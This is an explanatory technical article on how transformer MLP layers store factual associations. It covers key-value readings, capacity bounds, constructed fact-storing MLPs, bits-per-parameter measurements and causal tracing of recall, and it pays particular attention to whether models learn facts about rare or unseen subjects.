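# How transformer MLP layers store facts, and whether they learn them for rare or unseen subjects

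## What does it mean for a language model to know a fact from its weights?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a capable model can rank "Honolulu" at or near the top without an encyclopedia or a web search. The model keeps only its weights from training, a very large set of numbers that stay fixed while people use it, so Obama's birthplace must be recoverable from those numbers in some form. Considerable evidence suggests that most such facts are stored in one part of the network, the feed-forward or MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers.

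That picture comes mostly from famous subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares Obama with Brenda Johnston, a name about which the model has learned nothing. A model will still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", perhaps with "Portland", and the sentence reads as smoothly as the one about Obama. What the weights hold about a name like Brenda Johnston, or about someone the training text mentioned once, is much less settled than what they hold about a president.

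### One prompt, step by step

The standard design for a language model is the decoder-only transformer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives a readable account of how one works. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, we can treat the Obama prompt as eight tokens, one per word. The model then looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token in a table. At this point the vector for "Obama" would be the same in any sentence, apart from some information about its position. This vector is the first hidden state at that position, and each later step adds to it.

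The additions come from a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Attention moves information between positions. At the token "of", an attention layer computes how relevant each earlier token is and adds a correspondingly weighted mix of information from those tokens' hidden states. The MLP layer works on one position at a time and sees no other. It multiplies the hidden state by a first weight matrix, which produces a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function that suppresses the weak entries, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original length. If $h$ is the hidden state that enters a block at some position and $a$ is what attention adds there, then

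$$h' = h + a, \qquad h'' = h' + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,h')$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function and $h''$ goes on to the next block. (The formula omits a rescaling step before each layer, and some models have a third matrix in the MLP.) Researchers often read the first matrix as a set of keys, patterns to match, and the second as the values that the layer adds when a key matches. By Beckmann and Queloz's reckoning the MLP layers contain more than two thirds of a model's weights.

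In a decoder-only model, the hidden states at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The hidden states at "Obama" therefore depend on "Barack Obama" but not on the word "born" later in the sentence. Whatever the layers add at "Obama" has to concern him in general, because the part about birthplaces can only affect later positions.

After the last block, the model converts the hidden state at the final token, "of", into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. To generate text, the model picks a likely token, appends it to the prompt and repeats the process.

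Developers set the weights in pretraining, which runs the model on an enormous body of text. At each position, the training procedure takes the probability $p$ that the model gave to the actual next token and shifts all the weights slightly to reduce the penalty $-\log p$. *OLMoTrace* (2025) lists about 4.6 trillion tokens of pretraining text for OLMo 2, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, and only 1.6 billion for the post-training that turns the raw model into an assistant. The procedure does not specifically target facts. A sentence about Obama's birthplace incurs a smaller penalty once the weights link him to Honolulu, and if such sentences keep appearing, the link reduces the penalty often enough to be worth storing. It is far from obvious that this holds for a sentence that appears once in trillions of tokens.

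### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) defines a piece of factual knowledge as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu). This definition leaves out explanations, procedures and most of what a history book contains. Nearly all the experiments on this topic use triples because public databases such as Wikidata hold huge numbers of them, and a researcher can turn each one into a question with a known answer.

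Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights (its parameters) alone. Suppose a user pastes in a paragraph containing the sentence "Brenda Johnston comes from Leeds" and then asks where she was born. The model will probably answer "Leeds", using its weights to read the paragraph but taking the fact from the paragraph itself. An assistant with a search tool routinely combines facts from its weights with facts from the text it retrieves, so a correct answer is only weak evidence that its weights store the fact.

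Training can also separate the two abilities. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with models trained on anonymized text. Without any supporting passage, an ordinary Llama model with three billion parameters correctly completed 40.3% of a standard set of factual statements, while its counterpart trained on anonymized text completed 3.8%. On a second set of questions, the figures were 39.7% and 1.9%. This is direct evidence, though from small models, that removing names from the training text nearly eliminates recall from the weights.

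### Testing for knowledge, and the trouble with guesses

The two usual tests are the cloze test and closed-book question answering. In the cloze test, which is older, the model fills in the missing end of a statement. Petroni and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, converted triples into such statements and checked how highly a model ranked the right word against every other word in a fixed vocabulary. In closed-book question answering, a term from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, the model is given only the question and can't search a document collection.

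Most tests compare the model's output with a list of accepted answers, but the list is never complete, so they can mark correct answers wrong. When Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers that the automatic check had marked wrong, they found that only 62% were wrong. The rest were correct answers in different words, correct answers missing from the list, or responses to questions that nobody could have answered without knowing the date or article they referred to. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the weights, since a model may be able to reproduce a fact in a context like its training text and still fail a plain question about it.

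For rare subjects, the more important error is crediting a model with a fact it hasn't stored. In an example from *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024), a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored the writer's birthplace, or only that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. A model can also answer from the wording of the prompt alone. If "was born in" often precedes "London" in the training text, the model may answer "London" for an Adam Doe about whom it has stored nothing. These shortcuts are also in the weights, so they are parametric knowledge in a loose sense, but they contain no information about the particular person.

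Many studies of how models recall facts use CounterFact, a collection of factual prompts, and in particular 1,209 prompts that the model GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues inspected these and judged that the model probably relied on shortcuts for 510 of them, and that 365 concerned facts so obscure that it was unlikely to have memorized them. Both figures are estimates, and the second relies on page views, an imperfect measure. But even if they are only roughly right, the model may not have known a good part of the facts it was assumed to know.

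Asking a model the same question in several ways does not fully establish whether it knows the answer. Saynova and colleagues treat a prediction as confident if it appears among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. This filters out answers that the model produces more or less at random. But when they used invented names, which no model can have memorized facts about, they still collected over 8,000 confident predictions from each of three models. A model that guesses from the name can give the same answer across paraphrases because the name stays the same. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) uses hard wrong candidates as well as random ones, so that a vague sense of the right kind of answer is not enough to choose correctly.

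The choice of relation also matters. Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions over 16 relations, and found that accuracy generally rises with the subject's popularity. The relation "country" was an exception, with models scoring well on obscure and famous subjects alike, which suggests that they were inferring the answer from the name. A film's director is harder to infer from its title, and accuracy on those questions clearly rose with popularity. Correctly naming the director of an obscure film is therefore decent evidence of a stored fact, unlike correctly naming the country of an obscure village.

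A recent experiment suggests how often a model can guess correctly. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about events after March 2025, by which time OLMo 2 had already been released. They first asked three sizes of the model each question eleven times without options, and kept only the questions that no model ever answered correctly. When given the options, the largest model chose correctly about 44% of the time. Luck explains some of this, and clues in the wording of the options may explain more, but recall of the events can hardly explain much.

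### Well-represented, rare and unseen subjects

An exposure is one occurrence of a subject or a fact in the training data. Obama is a well-represented subject, with a vast number of exposures in many kinds of text. A rare subject has few, and an unseen subject has none. There is no agreed line between rare and well-represented. Ye and colleagues' rare group consists of entities that occur exactly once in the corpus. Mallen and colleagues look at the 4,000 PopQA questions with the least popular subjects, however many exposures those subjects have. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, call a question rare when fewer than 100 training documents bear on it. A fact with one exposure and a fact with ninety can therefore both be called rare, so a result about "rare facts" in one of these senses may not hold in another.

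Brenda Johnston is an example of an unseen subject because the model's training data doesn't mention this particular person. Her name, like the names of most unseen subjects, is not itself unseen, since both words are common and a large corpus will contain other people called Brenda Johnston. The model's weights respond to "Brenda" and "Johnston" and can supply what generally goes with such names (a woman, probably English-speaking), which is enough to make Portland a likelier guess than Osaka.

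An unseen fact about a known subject is also different from an unseen subject. Perhaps no training document records what Obama ate on a particular Tuesday in 1987, but a model asked about it can still draw on what it has learned about him, such as his connections to Hawaii, Chicago and law school. Its answer may be false but still depend heavily on those associations. Cheang and colleagues point out that a model can give "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace because the two names occur together so often. A model has no such associations to draw on when it gives a false birthplace for Brenda Johnston. The questions that Ye and colleagues call unseen concern later events, which can easily involve famous people, so their results are more relevant to unseen facts than to unseen subjects.

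### Why exposure is usually an estimate

Ideally, we would sort subjects into these groups by counting how often they appear in the training data, but outsiders cannot do this for most models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers and found that training data was among the topics they disclosed least about. Developers who publish a model's weights do not necessarily publish its training data (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). OLMo is one of the few models whose complete training text is open to search.

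Researchers have therefore used proxies. Mallen and colleagues use the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page, which are easy to obtain and require no access to a corpus. Kandpal and colleagues count documents in public corpora. For the question of where Dante was born, they count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, assuming that such documents often state the fact. When they checked 300 such documents by hand, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant, so the raw count overstates the number of real exposures. Counts from different corpora rank questions in much the same order (correlations of 0.87 to 0.97), which gives some justification for substituting one corpus for another. Most of those questions concern fairly common knowledge, though, and the agreement may well be weaker for rare facts. The method also cannot be used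 to study unseen facts, because Kandpal and colleagues discard every question with a count of zero as a probable error by the software that identifies the names.

Page views have a worse problem with rare entities, where they barely track how often a model saw each one in training. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the third generation of OLMo, and compared the counts with page views. The average rank correlation was 0.755 over the whole set, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.10 among the least-exposed entities, and 0.003 for people in that group. Some of the drop is expected when looking at a narrow slice of any scale, and the correlation also fell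 to 0.41 among the most-exposed entities, but 0.003 is effectively no relation. Page views can distinguish Obama from an obscure local politician, but they don't indicate which of two obscure politicians the model saw more often.

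## How can an MLP layer store facts, and how many?

An MLP layer contains nothing except two or three matrices of numbers, so any facts it stores must be patterns in those numbers. The standard account of how this could work rewrites the layer one neuron at a time. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write it as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V^{\top} f(Kx) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

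where $x$ is the hidden state that enters the layer, a vector of $d$ numbers, and $f$ is the nonlinear function. $K$ and $V$ each have $m$ rows, one for every neuron. ($K$ and $V^{\top}$ are the earlier $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$.) Row $k_i$ is the neuron's key. The layer takes the dot product of $x$ and $k_i$, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and passes it through $f$. A common choice of $f$, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and the layer multiplies the neuron's value $v_i$ by it and adds the product to the output. In the simplest case imaginable, one neuron's key would match the hidden state at "Obama" and no other, and its value would add the information that he was born in Honolulu.

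Most current models use a gated version with three matrices:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = B\big((Ax) \odot \sigma(Gx)\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron now has two input patterns, a row $a_i$ of $A$ and a row $g_i$ of $G$, and its activation is the product $(a_i \cdot x)\,\sigma(g_i \cdot x)$. If the gate pattern $g_i$ doesn't match, the neuron contributes little, even if $a_i$ matches well. The neuron's value is a column of $B$. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, note that recent Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models use layers from this family. We can still read such a layer as keys and values, where each pair of patterns acts as one key.

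### What the neurons of a trained model respond to

The formula can be read this way for any MLP, including one with random weights. To find out whether a trained model's keys match anything recognizable, Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer language model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They randomly picked 10 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, or 160 of 65,536 in total, and computed each one's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training text. (The prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) Graduate students in language processing then read the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most. They looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 and labelled each one as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

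The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6, and 65% to 80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. The patterns in layers 1 to 9 were mostly shallow. For example, one neuron in layer 1 responded to text that ended in the word "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16. One neuron in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows that had no obvious wording in common. An automated check of 1,600 neurons supported this difference. Deleting the last word of a prefix generally changed the activation more than deleting the first, but the effect was weaker in the upper layers, where neurons depend less on the exact last word.

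These patterns are mostly much broader than a fact. The examples include television shows, military bases and ranges of time, and a neuron that responds to television shows provides at most part of what a model knows about a particular show. The 25 strongest responses also don't show what a neuron does when it responds moderately, which is most of the time it responds.

The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and checked whether the top token was the one that followed the prefix that most activated the neuron. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. Starting at layer 11, the rate rose to 3.5%. Random choice would give 0.0004%, so keys and values in the upper layers match far more often than chance, but for the great majority of neurons the value's top token was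 not the next word. Values in the lower layers may encode information differently from the output matrix, in which case this test could not have detected what they contain.

A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's combined output gave the highest score to a token that no single neuron scored highest. If the layer stores facts, it probably spreads each one over many neurons.

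### Two facts in one matrix

It is easiest to see how facts can share weights if we drop the nonlinear function. The layer then reduces to a single matrix, $W = V^{\top}K$. Suppose that we want this matrix to store two birthplaces, Obama's and Dante's, and that the vectors for the two men have only three entries:

$$k_A = (1,0,0), \qquad k_B = (0,1,0)$$

Let the output have two entries, a score for Honolulu and a score for Florence, so that $v_A = (1,0)$ stands for Honolulu and $v_B = (0,1)$ for Florence. For each fact we form the outer product of value and key, a small matrix that contains every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. Then we add the two matrices:

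$$W = v_A k_A^{\top} + v_B k_B^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

To ask for Obama's birthplace, we multiply $W$ by his vector:

$$W k_A = v_A\,(k_A \cdot k_A) + v_B\,(k_B \cdot k_A) = 1 \cdot v_A + 0 \cdot v_B = (1, 0)$$

The answer is Honolulu, with no trace of Florence, because the two keys are orthogonal (their dot product is zero). But three-dimensional space has room for only three mutually orthogonal vectors, and a model has to deal with far more subjects than its hidden states have entries. So suppose instead that Dante's vector is $k_B = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. It still has length 1, but its dot product with Obama's is now 0.6. If we rebuild $W$ and repeat the query, we get

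$$W k_A = v_A + 0.6\, v_B = (1, 0.6)$$

Honolulu still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. The unwanted 0.6 is called interference, or cross-talk. One more fact is enough to cause an error. Machiavelli was also born in Florence, and if his vector is $k_C = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, storing his birthplace adds $v_B k_C^{\top}$ to the matrix. The query for Obama now gives $(1, 1.2)$, so the layer returns Florence. Obama's fact is still stored, since $v_A k_A^{\top}$ is still one of the terms in the sum, but the combined interference from the other two facts is larger than its contribution.

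Nonlinearity can fix this. Suppose the layer weights each value by the square of the dot product. The perfect match stays at 1, while each partial match shrinks from 0.6 to 0.36, so the query for Obama gives $(1, 0.72)$ and Honolulu again has the highest score. A gated layer can compute this square exactly. If both of a neuron's patterns equal $k_B$ and $\sigma$ leaves its input unchanged, the activation is $(k_B \cdot x)^2$.

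### How a layer holds more facts than it has neurons

Interference is much easier to control when vectors have many entries. In $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ vectors can be mutually orthogonal, but far more can be nearly orthogonal. Two random vectors of length 1 with 1,024 entries typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or 0.03, positive or negative. If both the subjects and the objects have random vectors, each additional fact typically shifts a wrong answer's score by the product of two such numbers, about $1/d$. These shifts are as often negative as positive, so they largely cancel, and $F$ facts produce interference of about $\sqrt{F}/d$. The right answer scores about 1, so the matrix keeps working until $F$ gets near $d^2$. With 1,024 entries, that is about a million facts, compared with 1,024 for orthogonal vectors.

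That estimate ignores the logarithmic factors needed to protect every fact at once. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove that a $d \times d$ matrix can store $N$ associations between random vectors as long as $d^2$ exceeds $N$ times a power of $\log N$. Their proof requires every subject to have a different object. Otherwise the capacity can drop to about $d$, as the Machiavelli example suggests, because the interference from subjects with the same object all affects the score of the same wrong answer.

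For an MLP with $m$ neurons, they prove that the capacity is close to $m \times d$, again up to logarithmic factors. A layer of the size that Geva and colleagues studied has an $m \times d$ of about 4.2 million against 4,096 neurons. In outline, the construction sets the neurons' keys $w_i$ to random directions and then computes each neuron's value from the complete list of facts:

$$v_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, h(w_i \cdot e_x)$$

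Here $e_x$ is the vector of subject $x$, $u_{f(x)}$ is the vector of the object that goes with it, and $h$ is a suitable polynomial. Each neuron's value is a weighted sum of all the object vectors, where each weight depends on how the neuron responds to that object's subject. When the layer receives one subject's vector, it adds up the neurons' values in proportion to their activations. The right object's vector dominates this total, and the others nearly cancel. The result is approximately the sum from the worked example, with the dot products raised to a higher power than two.

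Every neuron in such a layer contributes to every fact. In the worked example, a neuron's key could be Obama's vector, but in this construction the neurons' keys are unrelated to particular subjects. Work on capacity often uses "key" to mean the subject's vector instead, though "subject vector" is a clearer term.

Nichani and colleagues also trained small matrices and MLPs to store as many associations as they could with at least 99% accuracy, and the capacities grew in line with $d^2$ and $m \times d$, as the proofs predict. They then studied a complete one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation among random filler tokens and produce the matching object. They prove that it can answer every question correctly if it has enough weights in either the MLP or the attention layer, where the number needed is roughly proportional to the number of facts. Under this theory, attention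 layers could store facts just as well. During training, a simplified version of the model also went through a stage in which its answer depended only on the relation, so a question about a capital would produce common capitals whatever the country.

### MLPs built to store a chosen set of facts

Any storage method needs about 20 bits to record which of a million possible objects goes with a subject, because $2^{20}$ is about a million. A million such facts therefore take about 20 million bits. If each weight can hold a fixed number of bits, the number of weights needed for $F$ facts with $F$ possible objects must grow at least as fast as $F \log F$. The number of weights that Nichani and colleagues prove is enough for their MLP exceeds this minimum by a factor of $\log^{11} F$, which is enormous for any realistic $F$. Researchers at Stanford have since removed this extra factor with MLPs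 whose weights they calculate directly from a list of facts.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia et al., 2025) splits the problem into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each subject vector into a short code of about $\log F$ numbers for the right object. The decoder expands the code into a full-length vector that scores higher with the right object than with any other.

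To build the encoder, they choose the gate matrix $G$ at random. With $G$ fixed, the output depends linearly on the remaining matrix $A$, so finding an $A$ that gives every subject its code means solving linear equations. A solution exists for practically any set of subject vectors if the layer has at least as many adjustable weights as equations. Each number in the code requires about $2F$ weights, so the total is on the order of $F \log F$. The decoder can be a random matrix because projecting vectors into a few random dimensions preserves their dot products well enough for the right object to still score highest. Multiplying the decoder into the encoder's last matrix gives an ordinary gated MLP.

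The size of the MLP needed also depends on how well separated the objects' vectors are. Dugan and colleagues define a measure of this separation, called decodability, and find that it predicts the necessary size ($R^2$ above 0.97) both for the MLPs they construct and for those they train on the same facts. Their construction needs between 5 and 150 times fewer weights than the earlier one. Trained MLPs hold the same facts in about 20 times fewer weights than the constructed ones, but this gap shrank to about four times when they used training to find the encoder and the decoder separately. The constructed and trained MLPs grow at the same rate as facts are added, so the construction may capture the principle, but training evidently packs the facts in more tightly than anyone can yet do by calculation.

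An MLP in a transformer also has to receive the right query from the attention layer. To test this, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, built an MLP that stored a set of facts, froze its weights, put it in a one-layer transformer and trained the rest. Each input contained one subject token among meaningless ones, and the model had to produce the object at the end. They first had to make the transformer use the same token vectors as the MLP, freeze the rescaling step before the MLP, remove the connections that carry a layer's input past that layer, and fix the attention matrices that could otherwise have altered the information in transit. They explain that without such changes the transformer could bypass the MLP or memorize the facts in its attention weights. They expect that later work can relax these restrictions.

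Then they replaced the MLP with one that stored different facts about the same subjects. The transformer gave the new answers with over 99% accuracy and no further training. In a related test with synthetic sentences about books and their authors, the new MLP again supplied the new facts, and the prediction error on all other tokens rose by only about 3%. The attention layer had learned to send a query to whatever MLP was there, without storing the answers itself. This clearly shows that a transformer can divide the work this way, but it is weak evidence that ordinary models do, because the experimenters had blocked the alternatives in advance.

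Dugan and colleagues also found that spreading the objects' vectors further apart let them fit more facts into an MLP, but the transformer then retrieved a smaller share of the stored facts. Transformers had more trouble using MLPs whose output changed sharply with small changes in the input.

Garcia and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, made this problem the centre of their analysis in July 2026. Attention never delivers a subject's vector exactly. It delivers a slightly contaminated one, so it isn't enough for the right object to win narrowly when the input is perfect. The margin, which is the lead of the right object over a wrong one, has to be comfortably above zero. Their simplest MLP uses random matrices for $A$ and $G$, drops $\sigma$, and calculates $B$ from the facts, which amounts to the squared dot products of the worked example. For evenly spread random vectors,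 they prove that the smallest margin is at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m d}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The 1 is the signal from the fact itself, and the subtracted term is the cross-talk from all the others. To keep the margin positive, $m \times d$ has to grow in step with $F \log F$, so this design also reaches the theoretical minimum rate. A refined version, which fits all three matrices to the facts, needs 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained MLP, or at most three times as many when both sit inside a transformer.

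They also used the swap to revise facts. In a one-layer transformer trained on sentences about books and authors, they changed 10% of the facts by inserting a newly trained MLP. The swap scored 0.999 on a measure that combines getting the changed facts right, leaving the others unchanged and handling rephrased prompts. The best existing method for editing weights scored 0.550. The comparison unfairly favors swapping in one respect, because this transformer had learned from the start to rely on a separate, frozen MLP, and no pretrained language model has done so.

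The title *MLPs are Hebbians* refers to the old idea that a memory can be a sum of outer products, like $W$ in the worked example. Garcia and colleagues prove that any MLP can be rewritten as such a sum over a set of example inputs, after a change of coordinates and under a mild condition. The proof is sound, but it works for any sufficiently varied set of inputs, whether or not they correspond to facts, so it doesn't show that a trained MLP contains a list of facts that can be read off.

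All of these constructions prove that MLP weights with certain abilities exist, but they can't show whether pretraining on ordinary text produces similar weights. Garcia and colleagues say that their analysis applies to constructed MLPs in a single-layer setting.

### Facts in the subject's vector

The constructions above treat the subject vectors as given, often random, and use the MLP to map them to the right objects. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, also let training adjust the subject vectors. They prove that those vectors can then store the facts, and that the MLP only has to select the fact needed to answer the question.

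In their construction, a subject's vector consists of several blocks, one for each relation. Obama's vector might have one block that encodes his birthplace, Honolulu, and another that encodes his occupation. The relation in the prompt opens the gate for one block and shuts the others. For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, the vectors must be about $6R \log N$ long, and the MLP needs a number of neurons of the same order, far too few to hold the $N \times R$ facts. The facts are instead stored in the embedding table, the model's list of token vectors. This table has to hold a long vector for each of the $N$ subjects, so the total number of weights is similar to that of the other designs.

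Training finds this kind of solution on its own. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with up to 16 random facts each. When training could adjust the subject vectors, vectors of length 128 were enough to memorize every fact. When the researchers froze the vectors at random values, the model needed a length of at least 512 for 16 relations. With adjustable vectors, a simple linear map could read almost every fact directly from the subject's vector. With frozen vectors, a linear map did no better than chance, because a random vector contains no information about its subject.

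They then ran roughly the reverse of the MLP swap by Dugan and colleagues, in which a new MLP brought new facts with it. They kept the trained MLP, drew a new set of random facts, and calculated new subject vectors to encode them. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without retraining, so its MLP had learned a general procedure for selecting an answer. Both groups used one-layer transformers, but they differed in which weights training could adjust, and that seems to have determined where the facts were stored.

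The two arrangements also produce different errors. When Ravfogel and colleagues made the vectors too short to hold all the facts, 78% to 84% of the errors were correct facts about the right subject but for the wrong relation, such as Obama's occupation instead of his birthplace. Only 0.37% would be of this kind by chance. Models with frozen vectors made this mistake much less often at similar accuracy.

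It isn't obvious how this carries over to a large language model. "Barack Obama" is at least two tokens, and the embedding table has no row for the pair, so the layers would have to assemble a vector for him as they process his name. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such vectors in five pretrained models with 0.5 billion to roughly 14 billion parameters. They trained linear maps to predict an attribute, such as a birthplace, from the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name. For people, the average score was 0.44 at the very bottom of the model and 0.69 at the best layer, usually between half and four-fifths of the way up. (The score is 1 if the right token always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.) Part of the 0.44 probably comes from guessing based on the name, but the rise to 0.69 has to come from what the layers add.

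Ravfogel and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as correlational. The maps show that the information is present in the hidden state, but not which weights put it there or whether the model uses it. The lower-layer MLPs could well be the source. In that case, a single model would contain both arrangements, with some MLPs storing facts about a subject and later layers selecting from what those MLPs add.

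### How many bits a trained transformer can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, made the most careful measurement of how much trained transformers can store. They used invented facts so that they knew exactly what the training text contained. They generated between 10,000 and 10 million fictional people, each with a random name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and a work city determined by the employer. They wrote short biographies of these people using 50 sentence templates for each attribute, with the sentences in random order, so that the training data repeated each fact many times but rarely repeated the same text. They trained GPT-2-style models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters from scratch on these biographies.

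Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model had learned in bits rather than by its percentage of correct answers, because a birth date is harder to guess than a gender. If there are 200 possible birth cities, a model that gives each a probability of 1/200 has learned nothing about where a person was born. A model that gives the right city a probability of 1 has learned $\log_2 200$, or 7.6 bits, and one that splits its probability equally between the right city and one other has learned 6.6 bits. One person's attributes total 47.6 bits, and the name adds a few more.

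With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. This held across model depths and sizes, except that single-layer models stored slightly less. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the biographies of about four million people. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined, though this estimate rests on a rough guess about how much knowledge a page of text contains. The 2-bit figure is better supported, and it held when they rounded the weights to 8 bits each after training. Rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7.

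With 100 exposures, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li call facts with 100 exposures rare, but many of the subjects that other researchers call rare have far fewer. The conditions were also favorable, because every fact in a given run had the same number of exposures and there was no more frequent text to compete with. How much a model retains from 100 exposures seems to depend heavily on the rest of its training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with text they call junk, at seven tokens of junk to one of biography, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts with 100 exposures, 3 for facts with 300, and 1.3 for facts with 1,000. Marking each biography with a special token at the start reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

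Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models with MLP layers shrunk by "a 1/4 factor", which seems to mean to a quarter of the usual size, and models with no MLP layers. At 1,000 exposures, neither change made much difference to capacity per parameter, and models without MLP layers still stored about 2 bits per parameter. At 100 exposures, shrinking the MLP layers still had almost no effect, but leaving them out reduced capacity per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5.

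The gated MLPs used in current models also matched ordinary MLPs at 1,000 exposures, apart from some very small models. At 100 exposures, models with ordinary MLPs stored up to 1.3 times as much as models with gated ones. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this difference to gated MLPs training less stably and therefore more slowly. Their explanation is compatible with Dugan and colleagues' finding that gated and ordinary MLPs need almost the same number of weights to store the same facts, because that study trained its MLPs for as long as they needed.

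Attention layers can store facts on their own, as the proofs by Nichani and colleagues also imply, so we can't deduce from the architecture where an ordinary model stores them. The experiment doesn't show this either, because a model trained with MLP layers may depend on them even though a model trained without them learns to manage. The result at 100 exposures does suggest that MLP layers help a transformer learn facts from fewer repetitions. Allen-Zhu and Li made this comparison at 100 and 1,000 exposures, so it is unclear whether the advantage grows or disappears for a fact that a model sees only once or twice.

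## How does a model get from a subject's name to a fact about it?

Attention layers and MLP layers can both store facts. To find out which of them an ordinary model relies on, researchers have to use causal interventions, in which they change, block or restore one part of the computation while the model answers and measure how the output changes. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used this method to trace recall through two older models, GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters). They gave each model about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completes correctly. Their running example is "Beats Music is owned by", which is completed by "Apple".

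They concluded that recall usually takes three steps. First, early MLP layers add information about the subject to the hidden state at the last token of its name, here "Music". Then information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention at that token extracts the right attribute, "Apple", from the information at "Music".

Saynova and colleagues later found many probable shortcuts in the GPT-2 prompts, so the three steps describe how the model reaches correct answers, some of which will have been good guesses.

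### Early layers build up the subject

The last token of a name is the first position where attention can use the whole name. Geva and colleagues call the hidden state there the subject representation. To see what it contains, they converted it into token scores with the model's output matrix, as if it were the final hidden state, and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 include "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". For "Joe Montana", the top tokens in GPT-J include "NFL" and "quarterback".

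They then collected about 1,100 tokens per subject from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it, and calculated what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in that collection. This share, which they call the attributes rate, rose through the layers to almost 50%. In GPT-2's embedding table, before the first layer, it averaged 19.3% for the best single token of a name and 4.1% for the mean of the name's token vectors, so most of the information must come from the layers.

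To find out which layers add these attributes, they zeroed the output of ten consecutive MLP layers at the subject's last token. Doing this to the early MLP layers of GPT-2 cut the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%, and GPT-J showed a similar pattern. This is good evidence that the early MLP layers supply most of what the model adds about a subject. We can call the weights that do this for a particular subject that subject's pathway.

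The attributes rate is a loose measure, however, because it counts any uncommon word that Wikipedia uses near the subject's name, so "hockey" counts for every hockey player. Geva and colleagues found that individual neurons made equally broad contributions. For Leonard Bernstein, one of the most influential neurons in layer 4 promoted "violin", "rehearsal" and "opera", which would suit thousands of other musicians. A pathway may consist largely of such shared neurons in an unusual combination.

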